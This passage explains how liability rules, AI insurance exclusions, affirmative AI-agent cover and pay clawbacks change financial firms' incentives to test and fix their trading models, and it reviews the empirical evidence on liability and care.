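Policyholders can argue that an exclusion is unclear if its definition is broad enough to include decades-old software, and courts read unclear exclusions against the insurer. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A firm that waits for a court to settle the question has to fund its own defence in the meantime, so negotiating the wording at renewal is better.

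Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers were moving from policies that don't mention AI to policies that explicitly cover or exclude it. The insurer Cowbell will start selling one new policy on 1 January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it may cover misdirected transactions and claims of algorithmic discrimination. Those risks differ from the losses a sound agent makes because the market changed, so a firm should ask whether the policy covers such losses before relying on it.

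An insurance exclusion changes incentives as well as who pays. A manager with $60 million had little reason to buy the robust system if the insurer never examined the manager's model. Once an exclusion puts the loss back on the manager, buying it makes sense again. For a manager with $15 million, the exclusion mostly means that clients are not compensated.

### Pay that the firm can take back

Even when a firm bears all its losses, the people making its decisions may not. Suppose the $50 million is now the firm's own money, and the head of trading receives 10% of each year's profit. The strategy earns $8 million in a normal year, or $6 million with the robust system. With or without the system, a regime change causes a loss for the year, and the head of trading gets no bonus. The average bonus is $720,000 without the system and $540,000 with it, so the head of trading has a reason to argue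 against buying the system even though it would help the firm.

A clawback lets the firm recover earlier bonuses after a loss. If the firm takes back 10% of the loss, up to the last three years' bonuses, and those years were normal, the head of trading's average annual bonus is about $480,000 without the robust system and $500,000 with it. The head of trading then slightly prefers the robust system. If the clawback reaches back only two years, the average without the system rises to $560,000, and skipping the system pays better again. The clawback has to be long because regime changes come only once in ten years, but staff may move to a firm with a shorter one.

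The best-known American rule, which the SEC adopted in 2022, requires a listed company to recover executives' incentive pay only after it restates its accounts. A loss caused by a model doesn't trigger recovery if the accounts record it correctly, so a firm that wants to recover pay after such a loss has to write that into its own contracts.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured whether a change in liability led financial firms to test their models more or differently. Shavell proves his results from assumptions, and Yadav argues from legal reasoning and individual incidents. The $2 million and $50 million in the example are invented, and whether a real firm should buy would depend on its own figures.

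Evidence from outside finance shows that liability affects how careful people are. Using data from American states from 1970 to 1998, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The effect may be different for a bank's model team, which, unlike individual drivers, is supervised by examiners, auditors and managers.

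Firms can also respond to liability by keeping assets out of claimants' reach. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that firms' attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A trading group could similarly put its riskiest strategy in a subsidiary with $15 million in assets.

The closest evidence about financial models comes from bank capital rules. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined loans by German banks after regulators let banks use their own risk models to set their capital. The banks systematically understated risk, and those that gained most from doing so understated it more. The rule rewarded low risk estimates with lower capital requirements. A liability rule that rewards good-looking test results could similarly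 encourage firms to understate risk.

Court cases can't show how often liability leads firms to fix their models. They cover firms such as Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg, which left known errors alone even though both faced liability, but not firms that fixed their models because they feared a lawsuit. The April 2026 guidance on model risk may offer a better test, because regulators now expect it to matter less to banks with between $1 billion and $30 billion in assets. Researchers with access to supervisory data could compare how often those banks test their models before and after the change, using larger banks as a control group. This would measure only the effect of supervision, which is one part of liability exposure.
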